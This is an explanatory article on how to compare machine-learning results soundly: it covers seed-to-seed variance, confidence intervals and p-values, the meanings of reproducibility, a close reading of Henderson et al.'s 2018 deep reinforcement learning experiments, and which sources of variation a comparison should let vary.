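# Effect sizes and meta-analysis for comparing machine-learning results: Henderson et al. (2018) and the reproducibility debate

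## What a comparison of machine-learning results has to show

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most research papers in the field propose a method and compare its score on a shared test (a benchmark) with that of an existing method (the baseline). If the new score is higher, researchers usually conclude that the new method is better. Two papers that Peter Henderson wrote with different co-authors challenged this habit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2018, showed that scores can vary widely for reasons unrelated to a method's merit. *Distilling Information from a Flood* (Henderson and Brunskill, 2018) proposed that the field borrow systematic review and meta-analysis, which medicine uses to combine the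 results of many studies. The debate that followed draws mostly on old statistics and concerns what evidence a researcher needs to say that one method beats another, and by how much.

### One run each

In a hypothetical comparison, method A answers 81.2% of the test questions correctly and the baseline, method B, answers 80.4%. The researchers trained and tested each method once. What can a reader conclude?

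The result shows only that one trained copy of A beat one trained copy of B by 0.8 points on these questions. A run is one complete execution of training and evaluation, and it yields one score. Every run involves chance because the program draws random numbers to set the network's starting values and to shuffle the training data. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator and so determines all those draws. A new seed gives a new score, and we can't tell from a single run how different that score would be.

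The score also depends on the configuration a researcher chooses: the network, the code, the data split, the evaluation software and the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. For example, researchers might try forty learning rates for A but take B's from an old paper. Jessica Hullman (2021) points out in *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* that researchers have an incentive to tune their own method hard but none to improve the baseline.

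How much the seed matters depends on what the claim is about. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) distinguish a model (a network design with its standard way of starting the training) from an instance (one trained copy). For a firm that must install one of the two copies, 81.2 against 80.4 is relevant evidence. A scientist wants to know which design is better and uses the instances only to find that out. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined a Go-playing program that trains successfully from only one seed, and doubted whether anyone should publish it. Another commenter replied that a program able to beat the best humans would still be an amazing result, which new matches could confirm, and that dependence on the seed counts against a separate claim about the training algorithm. That reply seems right, but a paper that reports 81.2 against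 80.4 is usually making the claim about the algorithm.

### What a few more runs would add

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek, and for several weeks they read small gaps between training recipes as real effects. Then they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs exceeded every effect of data or recipe that they had measured. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Two of the scores are nearly the same, and the researchers suspect that training occasionally collapses more than that scores vary evenly from seed to seed.

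Suppose that A and B are much better behaved than this, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1.0 point each. Two runs of the *same* method would then differ by 0.8 points or more about 57% of the time, so the gap between A and B is no larger than the gap to expect from running B twice. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (October 2026) applies a stricter rule to its main comparisons, under which a difference exceeds run-to-run variation only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that differ only in seed. For A and B, that threshold would be about 2.8 points.

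More runs make it possible to detect a smaller difference. Suppose the researchers run each method five times and get averages of 81.2 and 80.4, again with standard deviations of 1.0. The standard error, which measures how precisely the runs estimate the mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or 0.45 for each method. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, warns that many authors choose the standard error because it is always the smaller of the two and makes their data look less variable. A table could report the same five runs as "81.2 ± 1.0" or "81.2 ± 0.45", so readers need to check which quantity follows the ± sign.

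The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.63 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 2.3 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. The data are therefore compatible with A being slightly worse than B or more than two points better.

The same information can be given as a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the methods had equal true means and every other assumption of the calculation held. Here it is about 0.24, so the result is not statistically significant by the conventional threshold of 0.05 or less. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If A were truly 0.8 points better, an experiment with five runs of each method would reach significance only about one time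 in five, so a nonsignificant result is very weak evidence that the methods are equal.

People often misread p-values and confidence intervals. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list 25 misinterpretations, several of which apply to the comparison of A and B. The p-value of 0.24 is not a 24% chance that the methods are equally good. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that there is no difference, and one below 0.05 does not show that the difference matters, because even a trivial gap becomes significant with enough runs. The 95% in a confidence interval is how often the procedure would capture the true value over many repetitions, not the chance that this particular interval contains it. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed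 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such errors in every group, including statisticians and teachers of methodology. Showing an estimate with its interval instead of a p-value reduced some of the errors, but many people still made them.

Scores also depend on which questions happen to be in the test, and repeated training does not remove this source of chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put this sampling error at ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 items and judged the variation between training runs to be roughly twice as large. They argue that papers reporting one score per configuration account at best for the sampling error.

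Many papers account for neither. Hullman describes how Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked twelve political-science papers that used machine learning to predict civil war. Nine gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

### Three questions that share a word

Suppose now that a second researcher wants to check the claim about A and B. There are three different things to find out:

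1. Can the same code give the same number again?
2. Would new runs lead to the same conclusion?
3. Would another team, with its own code and its own data, agree?

Reproducing a published number is mostly a matter of engineering. If researchers release their code and data and record the random seed, rerunning the program should give the same result, apart from small numerical differences between machines and software versions. The check is worth making because a claim has little support if its own code and data don't reproduce it. But a result can pass and still be wrong. Four of the civil-war papers claimed that machine learning had outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler technique. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and reproduced the published ranking of models in all four, but they also found that information from the test data, or a stand-in for the answer, had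 leaked into the training each time. After they corrected the errors, machine learning outperformed logistic regression in only one.

A fixed random seed makes a result repeatable but can hide whether new runs would support the same conclusion. Bouthillier and colleagues repeatedly trained eight network designs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each time from new random starting values. The ranking of the designs changed greatly from trial to trial. On CIFAR100, a harder collection of photographs, the ranking was steadier, but nobody could have known that from one trial. If the researchers had fixed the seed, their MNIST ranking would have been perfectly repeatable, but their conclusion would have held only for that seed. The paper's title, "Unreproducible Research is Reproducible", refers to findings that cannot be reproduced even though the methods behind them can.

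Having another team reproduce a result is the hardest test to pass and takes the most work to run. In the largest attempt in machine learning, Edward Raff tried to write new code for the methods of 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that the rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. They caution that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help.

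The word "reproducibility" is used for all three questions, and this has led to inconsistent descriptions of Raff's figure. Pineau and colleagues write that 63.5% of the results were "successfully replicated". Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen, in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility* (2023), write that only 63.5% of the same papers were "reproducible". In Pineau and colleagues' scheme, a result is reproducible if it holds when the same analysis is repeated on the same data, replicable if it holds on new data, robust if it holds under a new analysis or new code, and generalisable if it holds when both the data and the analysis change. Raff's fresh code would arguably count as a test of robustness, but neither description uses that word.

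In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers into eight topics. The papers had all been published since 2017 and described themselves as being about reproducibility or one of its near-synonyms. Repeatability, where the original authors rerun their own code and data, accounted for 12.9%. Reproducibility in a narrow sense, where a different team reruns the original code and data, accounted for 16.8%, and replicability, where a different team uses different code or data, for 15.8%. The largest group, at 19.8%, dealt with what they call model selection, which means reliably deciding which of two or more models is better.

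*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) records that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability to match the other sciences. Older papers can therefore use the two terms in the opposite senses from newer ones. Henderson and Brunskill, who cite the society's 2017 wording, speak of a method being "reproduced" across codebases and teams, which the society would now call replication. Asking what a researcher held fixed and what they changed is safer than relying on the word.

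### The two papers of 2018

The two Henderson papers deal with different parts of the problem, and a citation to "Henderson 2018" can blur them. Henderson and colleagues are concerned with the single study. Their subject is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and their experiments varied seeds, hyperparameters, tasks and codebases. Their main text asks researchers to do the following:

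- make many runs with different seeds, and average over them without picking the best;
- give confidence intervals, which they compute with the bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the observed scores with replacement many times;
- test whether differences are significant, and use power analysis to judge whether the number of runs is large enough;
- report all hyperparameters, implementation details, experimental setup and evaluation methods, for the baseline as fully as for the new method.

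Henderson et al. (2018) consider full reporting the most important step and do not specify a correct number of runs. They also want evidence that a baseline performs as well as originally reported, which would help address the concern about B's neglected learning rate.

An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how certain we can be that it differs from zero. The 0.8-point difference between A and B is an effect size in the units of the test. Other effect sizes divide the difference by a standard deviation, or give how often a run of one method beats a run of the other. Henderson and colleagues report effect sizes as percentage differences with intervals around them, but their main text does not call for combining effect sizes across studies.

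Henderson and Brunskill call for systematic reviews and meta-analyses of machine-learning results. A systematic review finds and selects studies by rules fixed in advance, and a meta-analysis statistically combines the effect sizes from several studies. Their example is batch normalisation, a common technique for steadying the training of a network. A single experiment, however many random seeds it uses, cannot show whether batch normalisation tends to improve results across many settings, or by how much.

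Combining effect sizes also avoids the errors that come from comparing only whether results are significant. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both observe a difference of 3, one with a standard error of 2 and the other with a standard error of 1. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, so a reader who looks only at significance would think the trials conflict, even though they found the same difference. Low power makes such false conflicts common. Even if a difference is real and each of two studies has an 80% chance of detecting it, there is a 32% chance that only one reaches significance. Readers can just as easily make the opposite error. Five studies with p-values of 0.10 all look like failures, but a standard formula for combining them gives a p-value of 0.01.

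Pooling comes late in the work because a meta-analysis of single runs has the same faults as those runs. Anyone who makes or judges a comparison first needs to know how much scores vary when the method stays the same, and the experiments of Henderson and colleagues are the natural place to start. The researcher then decides which sources of variation to include and how many runs to make. From the scores, the researcher can express the size of the difference on one task, summarise it over many tasks, and measure how much each experimental choice contributed. Only then does the researcher have sound results to pool with those of other teams, and a standard for judging what pooled studies have found and how far the field has changed its practice.

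## What Henderson et al. found when they repeated deep reinforcement learning experiments

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes a series of actions in an environment and receives numerical rewards. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise its expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. Much of the research uses simulated control tasks, in which the agent controls the joints of a simple body in a physics simulator and earns most of its reward by moving forward.

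An agent learns from data that its own actions produce, so training is unusually sensitive to chance. Two agents that start almost the same soon choose different actions, reach different states and learn from different data. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the cascading effect.

### The design

Henderson and colleagues tested four algorithms that other papers often used as baselines. All four are policy gradient methods, which estimate how small changes to the network's weights would affect the expected return, then adjust the weights to increase it.

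- TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) limits how far one update may change the policy.
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) replaces that limit with a penalty or a clipping rule.
- ACKTR also limits its updates, by a different approximation.
- DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) trains a second network to estimate how good each action is, and reuses stored experience.

The tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Most of the experiments used Hopper, a one-legged body whose episode ends when it falls, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose episodes never end early. The researchers trained five agents for each configuration, using the same five preset seeds throughout. Each run lasted two million time steps, and its score was the average return over the last 100 episodes. They changed one setting at a time and left the others at their defaults. The ± figures below are standard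 errors over five runs, so the standard deviations are about 2.2 times as large.

### Settings, tasks and code

The size of the policy network had one of the largest effects. On Hopper, PPO averaged 2,790 ± 62 with two layers of 64 units but only 61 ± 33 with layers of 400 and 300 units, a size that other papers had used. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered PPO's average from 2,201 to −1,180. Both drops are too large relative to their standard errors to be explained by chance. However, the larger network made little difference to TRPO on Hopper and may have helped DDPG on HalfCheetah, where the average rose from 4,198 ± 606 to 5,579 ± 354.

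Henderson and colleagues measured how much each update changed the policy and found the change 33.5 times as large with the big network. The clipping rule and learning rate that suited 64 units probably did not suit 400, so the results don't establish that PPO needs small networks. Varying one setting at a time can reveal that the best value of one setting depends on the others, but it can't show how well PPO would do with a large network and settings tuned to match.

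The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, also affected the scores. The default for TRPO was tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code scored 1,939 ± 140 with tanh and 3,041 ± 161 with ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. For PPO on the same task, using ReLU in the policy network raised the average from 2,201 to 2,971, while using it in the value network, which predicts the return, lowered the average to 1,288. A paper that reports using ReLU without saying in which network therefore omits a detail that may change the score by more than the improvement the paper claims.

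Some researchers who used DDPG multiplied every reward by a constant, often 0.1, before training. Henderson and colleagues found that this reward scale could have a large but inconsistent effect. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn at scales below 0.01, and the effect of the scale changed when they added layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range. They advise tuning the reward scale whenever DDPG serves as a baseline.

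No algorithm won on every task. The table gives bootstrap means with 95% confidence intervals, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 3,889 (2,288 to 5,132) | 1,255 (1,000 to 1,465) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,166) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (608 to 2,370) | 2,547 (1,876 to 3,218) | 2,965 (2,855 to 3,076) | 2,716 (2,589 to 2,848) |
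| Walker2d | 1,582 (902 to 2,175) | 2,285 (1,246 to 3,236) | 3,073 (2,958 to 3,183) | 2,927 (2,515 to 3,361) |
| Swimmer | 32 (22 to 46) | 50 (42 to 55) | 215 (142 to 288) | 108 (101 to 119) |

DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks, while TRPO came last on HalfCheetah and first on the others. A paper that introduced DDPG and tested it only on HalfCheetah would have made it look like the best algorithm. Returns can also mislead readers about what an agent has learned. On Swimmer, an agent that curls up and flails without swimming can collect a return of about 130, so Henderson and colleagues ask researchers to show videos of the trained agent as well as its returns.

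The codebase comparison is probably the most awkward result for anyone reading older papers. At default settings on HalfCheetah, TRPO scored 1,939 ± 140 in the original code, 834 ± 317 in the rllab library and 205 ± 256 in the OpenAI Baselines library. On Hopper, Baselines scored highest (2,828), just ahead of the original code (2,674) and far ahead of rllab (1,303). DDPG's scores on HalfCheetah ranged from 1,573 to 4,198 across three codebases.

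These choices can decide the outcome of a comparison. On HalfCheetah, PPO scores 2,201, which is almost 2,000 points more than TRPO with the Baselines code and 262 more than TRPO with the original code. When both policy networks use ReLU, PPO and the original TRPO code score about the same. The paper also reports more than one TRPO score for this task. The comparison of tasks above generally used Baselines at default settings, but it lists TRPO at 1,255 instead of 205.

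The codebases also differed in the models and settings they ran with. The rllab version of TRPO offered only a linear function for predicting returns, where the others used a neural network, and in at least one comparison rllab and the original code ran with larger batches of data. A researcher who downloads a baseline gets these differences along with the code, usually without noticing them, so the comparison is still relevant even if it is arguably unfair.

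More recent work has found the same problem in newer libraries. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari video games, with matching hyperparameters and five runs per game. Three implementations beat a professional human tester's score in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%, which the researchers attributed to serious bugs. Even the three good implementations differed significantly in nine games. In three of these, the cause was the limit on episode length, which was 108,000 frames in two libraries and higher in Baselines. The differences in the other six games remain unexplained.

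Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam, Henderson and others, the forerunner of "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters", using a different implementation of DDPG. Of the three findings they tested, only one held up, that a batch size of 128 worked best. They no longer found a clear advantage for the largest network over a medium-sized one, or for unscaled rewards over scaled ones. With five runs per setting, low statistical power could explain some of this change, so the evidence that the code reversed the findings is weaker than the evidence that implementations differ.

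### Ten runs split into two groups

The experiment that drew the most attention varied only the random seed. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, divided the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves were far apart. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the underlying scores, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Nagarajan and colleagues called this perhaps the paper's "most shocking result".

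There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the main text does not explain how Henderson et al. chose theirs. The supplement says the division was random and describes such splits for two algorithms on two tasks, of which the main text shows one. If a t-test works as intended, about 5% of splits, or about six of the 126, will pass the 0.05 threshold even though every run comes from the same method. One significant split is therefore not surprising, particularly if it is the most striking of several.

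The reported t-statistic and p-value also don't match as results of a single test. With five runs in each group, t = −9.09 corresponds to a p-value near 0.00002, about a hundredth of the one reported. They don't match because the researchers ran a test at each point along the training curve and then averaged the t-statistics and the p-values. An average of p-values is not itself a p-value, and the many points along the curve add little evidence because they all come from the same ten runs.

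A t of 9 would be surprising even for an unlucky split. If the ten scores were spaced like typical draws from a normal distribution, the most lopsided split, with the best five in one group and the worst five in the other, would give a t of only about 4.2. For t to reach 9 at any one point in training, the scores would have to form something like two tight clusters, one high and one low. That may have happened, but an average over the curve can't show whether it did. A test that assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, and counts how many of the 126 possible splits are at least as extreme as this one, can't give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008.

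In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often a random split produces a false difference. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah and tested whether the groups differed. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal spreads, found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time. A test based on bootstrap intervals did so about 10% of the time. Their opening example compares five runs each of "Algo1" and "Algo2" and finds a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both are the same implementation of DDPG.

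Henderson and colleagues write that changing the seeds can create "statistically different distributions", but the ten runs in the seed split came from one distribution by construction, so the test result was a false positive. The experiment shows how convincing a false difference can look, not that seeds routinely cause false positives in a proper t-test. Anyone who saw the two curves labelled "our method" and "baseline" would have believed in the improvement, and in 2018 many papers offered only such curves as evidence.

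The typical size of these accidental gaps matters more than one extreme case. In ten runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah, Colas and colleagues found a mean score of 3,690 and a standard deviation of 1,086. With that much variation, the means of two sets of five runs of the same method would differ by about 550 points on average, or 15% of the overall mean. Henderson and colleagues surveyed seven earlier papers, and none clearly used more than nine runs. Two made the problem worse by averaging only their best two, three or five runs.

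### The proposed remedies

Henderson and colleagues tried several statistical tools on their own data, including the bootstrap intervals in the table above. These intervals show that TRPO was steady on Hopper and that DDPG was not.

Henderson et al. also describe a way to check whether five runs are enough, borrowed from the testing of commercial websites. The researcher multiplies a method's scores by 1.25 to represent a 25% gain, then uses bootstrap simulations to see how often this "lift" is statistically significant. The lift was significant every time for TRPO and PPO on Hopper, so five runs would be enough to detect a 25% gain there, but it was never significant for DDPG on HalfCheetah.

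The result for DDPG on Hopper is stranger. The 25% increase in scores registered as a significant rise in 10% of the simulations, a significant fall in 29%, and no significant change in 61%. A sound procedure should almost never produce a significant fall when scores have gone up. The most likely explanation is that five widely spread scores are too few to resample from. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

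To compare two algorithms, the paper uses a t-test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a bootstrap interval for the percentage difference. Its worked example compares ACKTR with DDPG on Walker2d. ACKTR's average was 44% higher (2,285 against 1,582), but the 95% interval ran from −81% to 112%, and the t-test gave p = 0.33. The averages alone would not show that the data are compatible with ACKTR scoring anywhere from about a fifth of DDPG's score to more than twice as much.

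Henderson and colleagues explain the lack of significance by the overlap between the two methods' confidence intervals, but overlap is a poor test of significance. On HalfCheetah, the intervals for DDPG and PPO also overlap, yet the difference between them is significant in the paper's own t-test (p = 0.029). Two intervals can overlap somewhat while the interval for the difference, which is what the comparison is about, excludes zero.

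The percentage intervals are also flawed because they depend on which method is the baseline. With ACKTR as the baseline, DDPG scored 36% lower on Hopper, with an interval from −86% to −5%, which excludes zero. With DDPG as the baseline, ACKTR scored 56% higher in the same ten runs, with an interval from −88% to 123%, which includes zero. The t-test gives p = 0.20 whichever method is the baseline.

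Colas and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two methods in the share of runs that score below any given value. They argue that researchers should not use it to compare algorithms, because it can show only that two sets of scores come from different distributions, not which method is better. Suppose one method always scores close to 2,000 while another scores 1,000 or 3,000 with equal chance. With enough runs, the test will correctly report a difference even though the averages are equal.

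The objection is right when the goal is to rank methods, as it is in most papers. The test could still help a researcher check whether a change of code or hardware altered the results in any way. With five runs per method, though, it is very coarse. In the paper's tables, a gap of 0.6 gives p = 0.209 and the next possible gap, 0.8, gives p = 0.036. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test instead, and most of their paper is about how to calculate the number of runs it needs.

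### How much seeds matter now

The 2018 scores are outdated because newer versions have replaced the tasks and the Baselines code was last updated in 2020. A score of 2,790 is therefore not a reliable target for PPO on Hopper today. Researchers have studied the spread between runs more closely since 2018.

In early follow-up work, Nagarajan and colleagues investigated where the spread comes from. They built a version of deep Q-learning, another common algorithm, that gave identical results every time on the Atari game Breakout. They then reintroduced one source of randomness at a time, with five runs for each. Random starting weights alone produced a standard deviation of 44% of the mean final score. With every seed fixed, tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor still produced one of 12%. However, five runs are too few to estimate a spread well, and the researchers could not establish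 that starting weights mattered more than random exploration.

A single trained agent's scores can also vary widely from one play to the next. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten agents per algorithm on each of five Atari games and had every agent play 100 times. On Q\*bert, one algorithm's scores had two peaks, and its mean of 2,425 fell between them, among the least common scores. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution.

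Newer studies have enough runs to show the shape of the distribution across seeds clearly. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers PPO and a newer algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), on 59 simulated control tasks with 100 runs each. Some of the PPO distributions are close to normal, some are skewed and some have two peaks, usually because a run either solves the task or fails. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to evolve new reinforcement learning algorithms. Its runs on a small task called MountainCar scored near −130 if they succeeded and −200 if they failed. The average over three seeds was so misleading on this task that the paper reports ten seeds instead.

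The spread between seeds varies widely with the task and algorithm. In the PPO experiments of *RLDISCOVER*, three seeds on Hopper gave 3,575, 3,444 and 3,557, a standard deviation of about 2% of the mean. In its SAC experiments, one robot-arm task was solved on one seed of three. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training robots in the Gazebo simulator, had a spread between these two. Five runs of a hovering task with different seeds had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean, and five runs with the same seed ended with identical weights.

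Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, best show how this affects a typical comparison. They ran eight algorithms on eight safety-related tasks with 20 seeds. The 95% confidence interval extended on average 40% of the mean to either side with three seeds, and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on the easiest tasks and still about 30% on the hardest. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more. A small spread among three runs is therefore weak evidence that the true spread is small.

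Reinforcement learning is now also a standard way to train language models, and the evidence there is mixed. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. On its measure of behavioural dependence, the accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Each run's result was statistically significant against its own controls, but one accuracy run had a negative score while the other two were positive.

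Other studies report much steadier training. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, the standard deviation of the main accuracy score over three seeds was at most about half a point for models with 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. The smaller models' training conditions ranked in the same order on every seed. Three seeds per condition is a small sample, but the result suggests that the large variation between seeds seen in small control tasks need not carry over to large language models.

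*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), a study of agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, likewise describes seed variance as small. It reports average variances between 0.0025 and 0.0043. Because variance is in squared units, these correspond to standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.066, or 5 to 7 percentage points of success. That spread is small compared with the differences between configurations that the study examines, but large enough to obscure a two-point improvement measured on one run of each method.

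An improvement can also mislead even when it is far larger than the variation between seeds. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained one agent with memory and one without on a small grid-world task, using the same 30 seeds for both. The standard deviation was 8 to 9 points for each agent. The agent with memory led by 25 points on average, scoring higher on 29 seeds and tying on one, so the difference was almost certainly not due to chance. But the agent without memory was a quarter of the size and could not tell how much of the episode had passed, even though the reward shrank with time. A memory-free network of equal size that also received the time step as an input came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory.

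## Deciding which sources of variation to let vary

Reveron-Fonseca's 30 seeds could not reveal that the comparison was unfair, because each agent's network size and inputs stayed the same in every run. Repeated runs measure only the effects of what changes between them. If a researcher trains two methods on one data split and with one set of hyperparameters each, the results apply to that split and those hyperparameters. Anyone who applies them more widely assumes that another split or hyperparameter search would have led to the same conclusion.

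A researcher who claims that a training method works well in general therefore has to vary far more sources of variation than a firm choosing between two trained copies. The table lists the main ones, roughly in the order they enter an experiment. The last four matter mostly for language models.

| Source | What changes | What the result covers if it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Data sample | Which examples go into the training and test sets | One split of the data |
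| Initial weights | The network's random starting values | One starting point |
| Data order | The sequence of training examples | One sequence |
| Augmentation | Random changes to training examples, such as cropping a photograph | One set of altered examples |
| Hyperparameter search | Which settings the search tries and picks | One search's choice |
| Hardware | The order in which a processor adds and rounds numbers | One machine and software version |
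| Test questions | Which questions the benchmark contains | Those questions |
| Prompt wording | The instructions and format around each question | One prompt |
| Decoding | How the program picks each word from the model's probabilities | One group of settings, or one random draw |
| Grading | How software finds and marks the answer, for example whether it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal | One marking program |

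### How large each source is

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variation in training. They used five tasks: recognising objects in small photographs, outlining objects in larger ones, judging the sentiment of a sentence, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they changed its seed 200 times and kept all other seeds fixed. To vary the data, they drew a new training set with replacement from the available examples and tested on examples that were not drawn.

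The data sample was the largest source of variance. Initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as data order. Half the variance is still about 70% of the standard deviation, so initial weights are not negligible, but researchers who change only those miss the largest source. Bouthillier and colleagues also ran three kinds of hyperparameter search, repeating each 20 times with up to 200 trials per search. On average, scores varied about as much with the chosen settings as with the initial weights. The separate variances don't add up to the total because the sources affect one another, and dividing the total among them requires an experiment that varies several together.

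The data sample seems to affect scores mostly because the test set is limited in size. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its score on n questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is right 80% of the time on 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points. Bouthillier and colleagues checked this formula on three tasks, and it roughly matched the variation they observed. The total variation was about as large as the typical gap between one published record and the next.

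The largest source of variation differs between settings. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained nine kinds of model on three text tasks, with 100 seeds for each model and task. Older statistical methods were stable. For transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, the F1-score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) had a standard deviation across seeds above 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases. Resampling the test questions usually gave a standard deviation of 0.015 or less. In these experiments, changing the seed produced about five times as much variation as changing the test questions.

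Failed training runs probably explain much of that spread. One fake-news model's published scores are the same as a program would get by giving every statement the same label. Yuan and Zobel trained three of the transformers at a single shared learning rate. They anticipate the objection that more tuning would have helped, and reply that it holds only if researchers may pick a seed after seeing the results. That is a good argument against picking a seed, but researchers can legitimately look for a learning rate at which fewer runs fail. Bouthillier and colleagues started from settings they already considered reasonable, which would make failed runs less common.

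Numerical noise can also be surprisingly large. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retrained their models with the same seed, and the scores varied almost as much as with new seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different graphics processors and from different versions of PyTorch, a common software library. They therefore restricted each task to specific machines and one PyTorch version, so their measurements leave out this source of variation.

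### Why more runs can stop helping

Suppose a researcher runs a method k times and keeps one choice fixed throughout, such as the hyperparameters from a single search. Each score is the method's true mean μ, plus an amount F due to the fixed choice, plus an amount E that is new in every run:

score = μ + F + E

Let σ² be the variance that scores would have if everything varied, and let ρ be the share of it that comes from the fixed choice. Then F has variance ρσ² and E has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging k scores divides the variance of E by k. It does nothing to F, because all k scores contain the same F. The variance of the average is therefore

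ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρσ²

Bouthillier and colleagues give the formula in the form on the right, where ρ is the correlation between runs. If the runs were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/k, which falls toward zero as k grows. If ρ is positive, the variance approaches ρσ² instead.

If ρ = 0.3, the mean of five runs has a variance of 0.44σ², so the five are worth 2.3 independent runs. The mean of a hundred runs has a variance of 0.01σ² + 0.297σ² = 0.307σ², so the hundred are worth only 3.3. No number of runs can be worth more than 1/ρ independent runs, which is about 3.3.

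The usual error bars are too small because the spread among the hundred scores reflects only E. A researcher would calculate a standard error of 0.08σ when the true figure is 0.55σ. A fixed choice does less harm if it affects both methods alike. If a split is easy for both A and B, much of that effect cancels when their scores are subtracted. The effects of hyperparameters don't cancel in this way because A and B each have their own.

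The complete remedy is a new hyperparameter search for every run, which few researchers can afford. For 100 runs, Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours when they reused the settings from one search. They then tested how much of the benefit the cheaper method could keep:

- With new initial weights only, 100 runs were never worth more than about two runs of the complete procedure.
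- With new data samples only, they were worth between two and ten.
- With everything except the search varying, they were worth between two and 100, depending on the task.

Letting more sources vary scatters the individual scores more but makes their average more precise, because each of those sources moves from F, which never averages out, to E, which does. This takes almost no extra compute because the number of training runs stays the same. However, the single search remained a serious limit on tasks where the best figure was still close to two.

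Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend using several random splits instead of one fixed test set. Researchers usually keep the test set fixed so that they can compare their results with older papers on the same examples, but a ranking on one set of examples may not hold on another set from the same source. Retraining a large language model on several data samples is usually too expensive, so the researcher can only state that the result covers one sample.

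### Variation in testing language models

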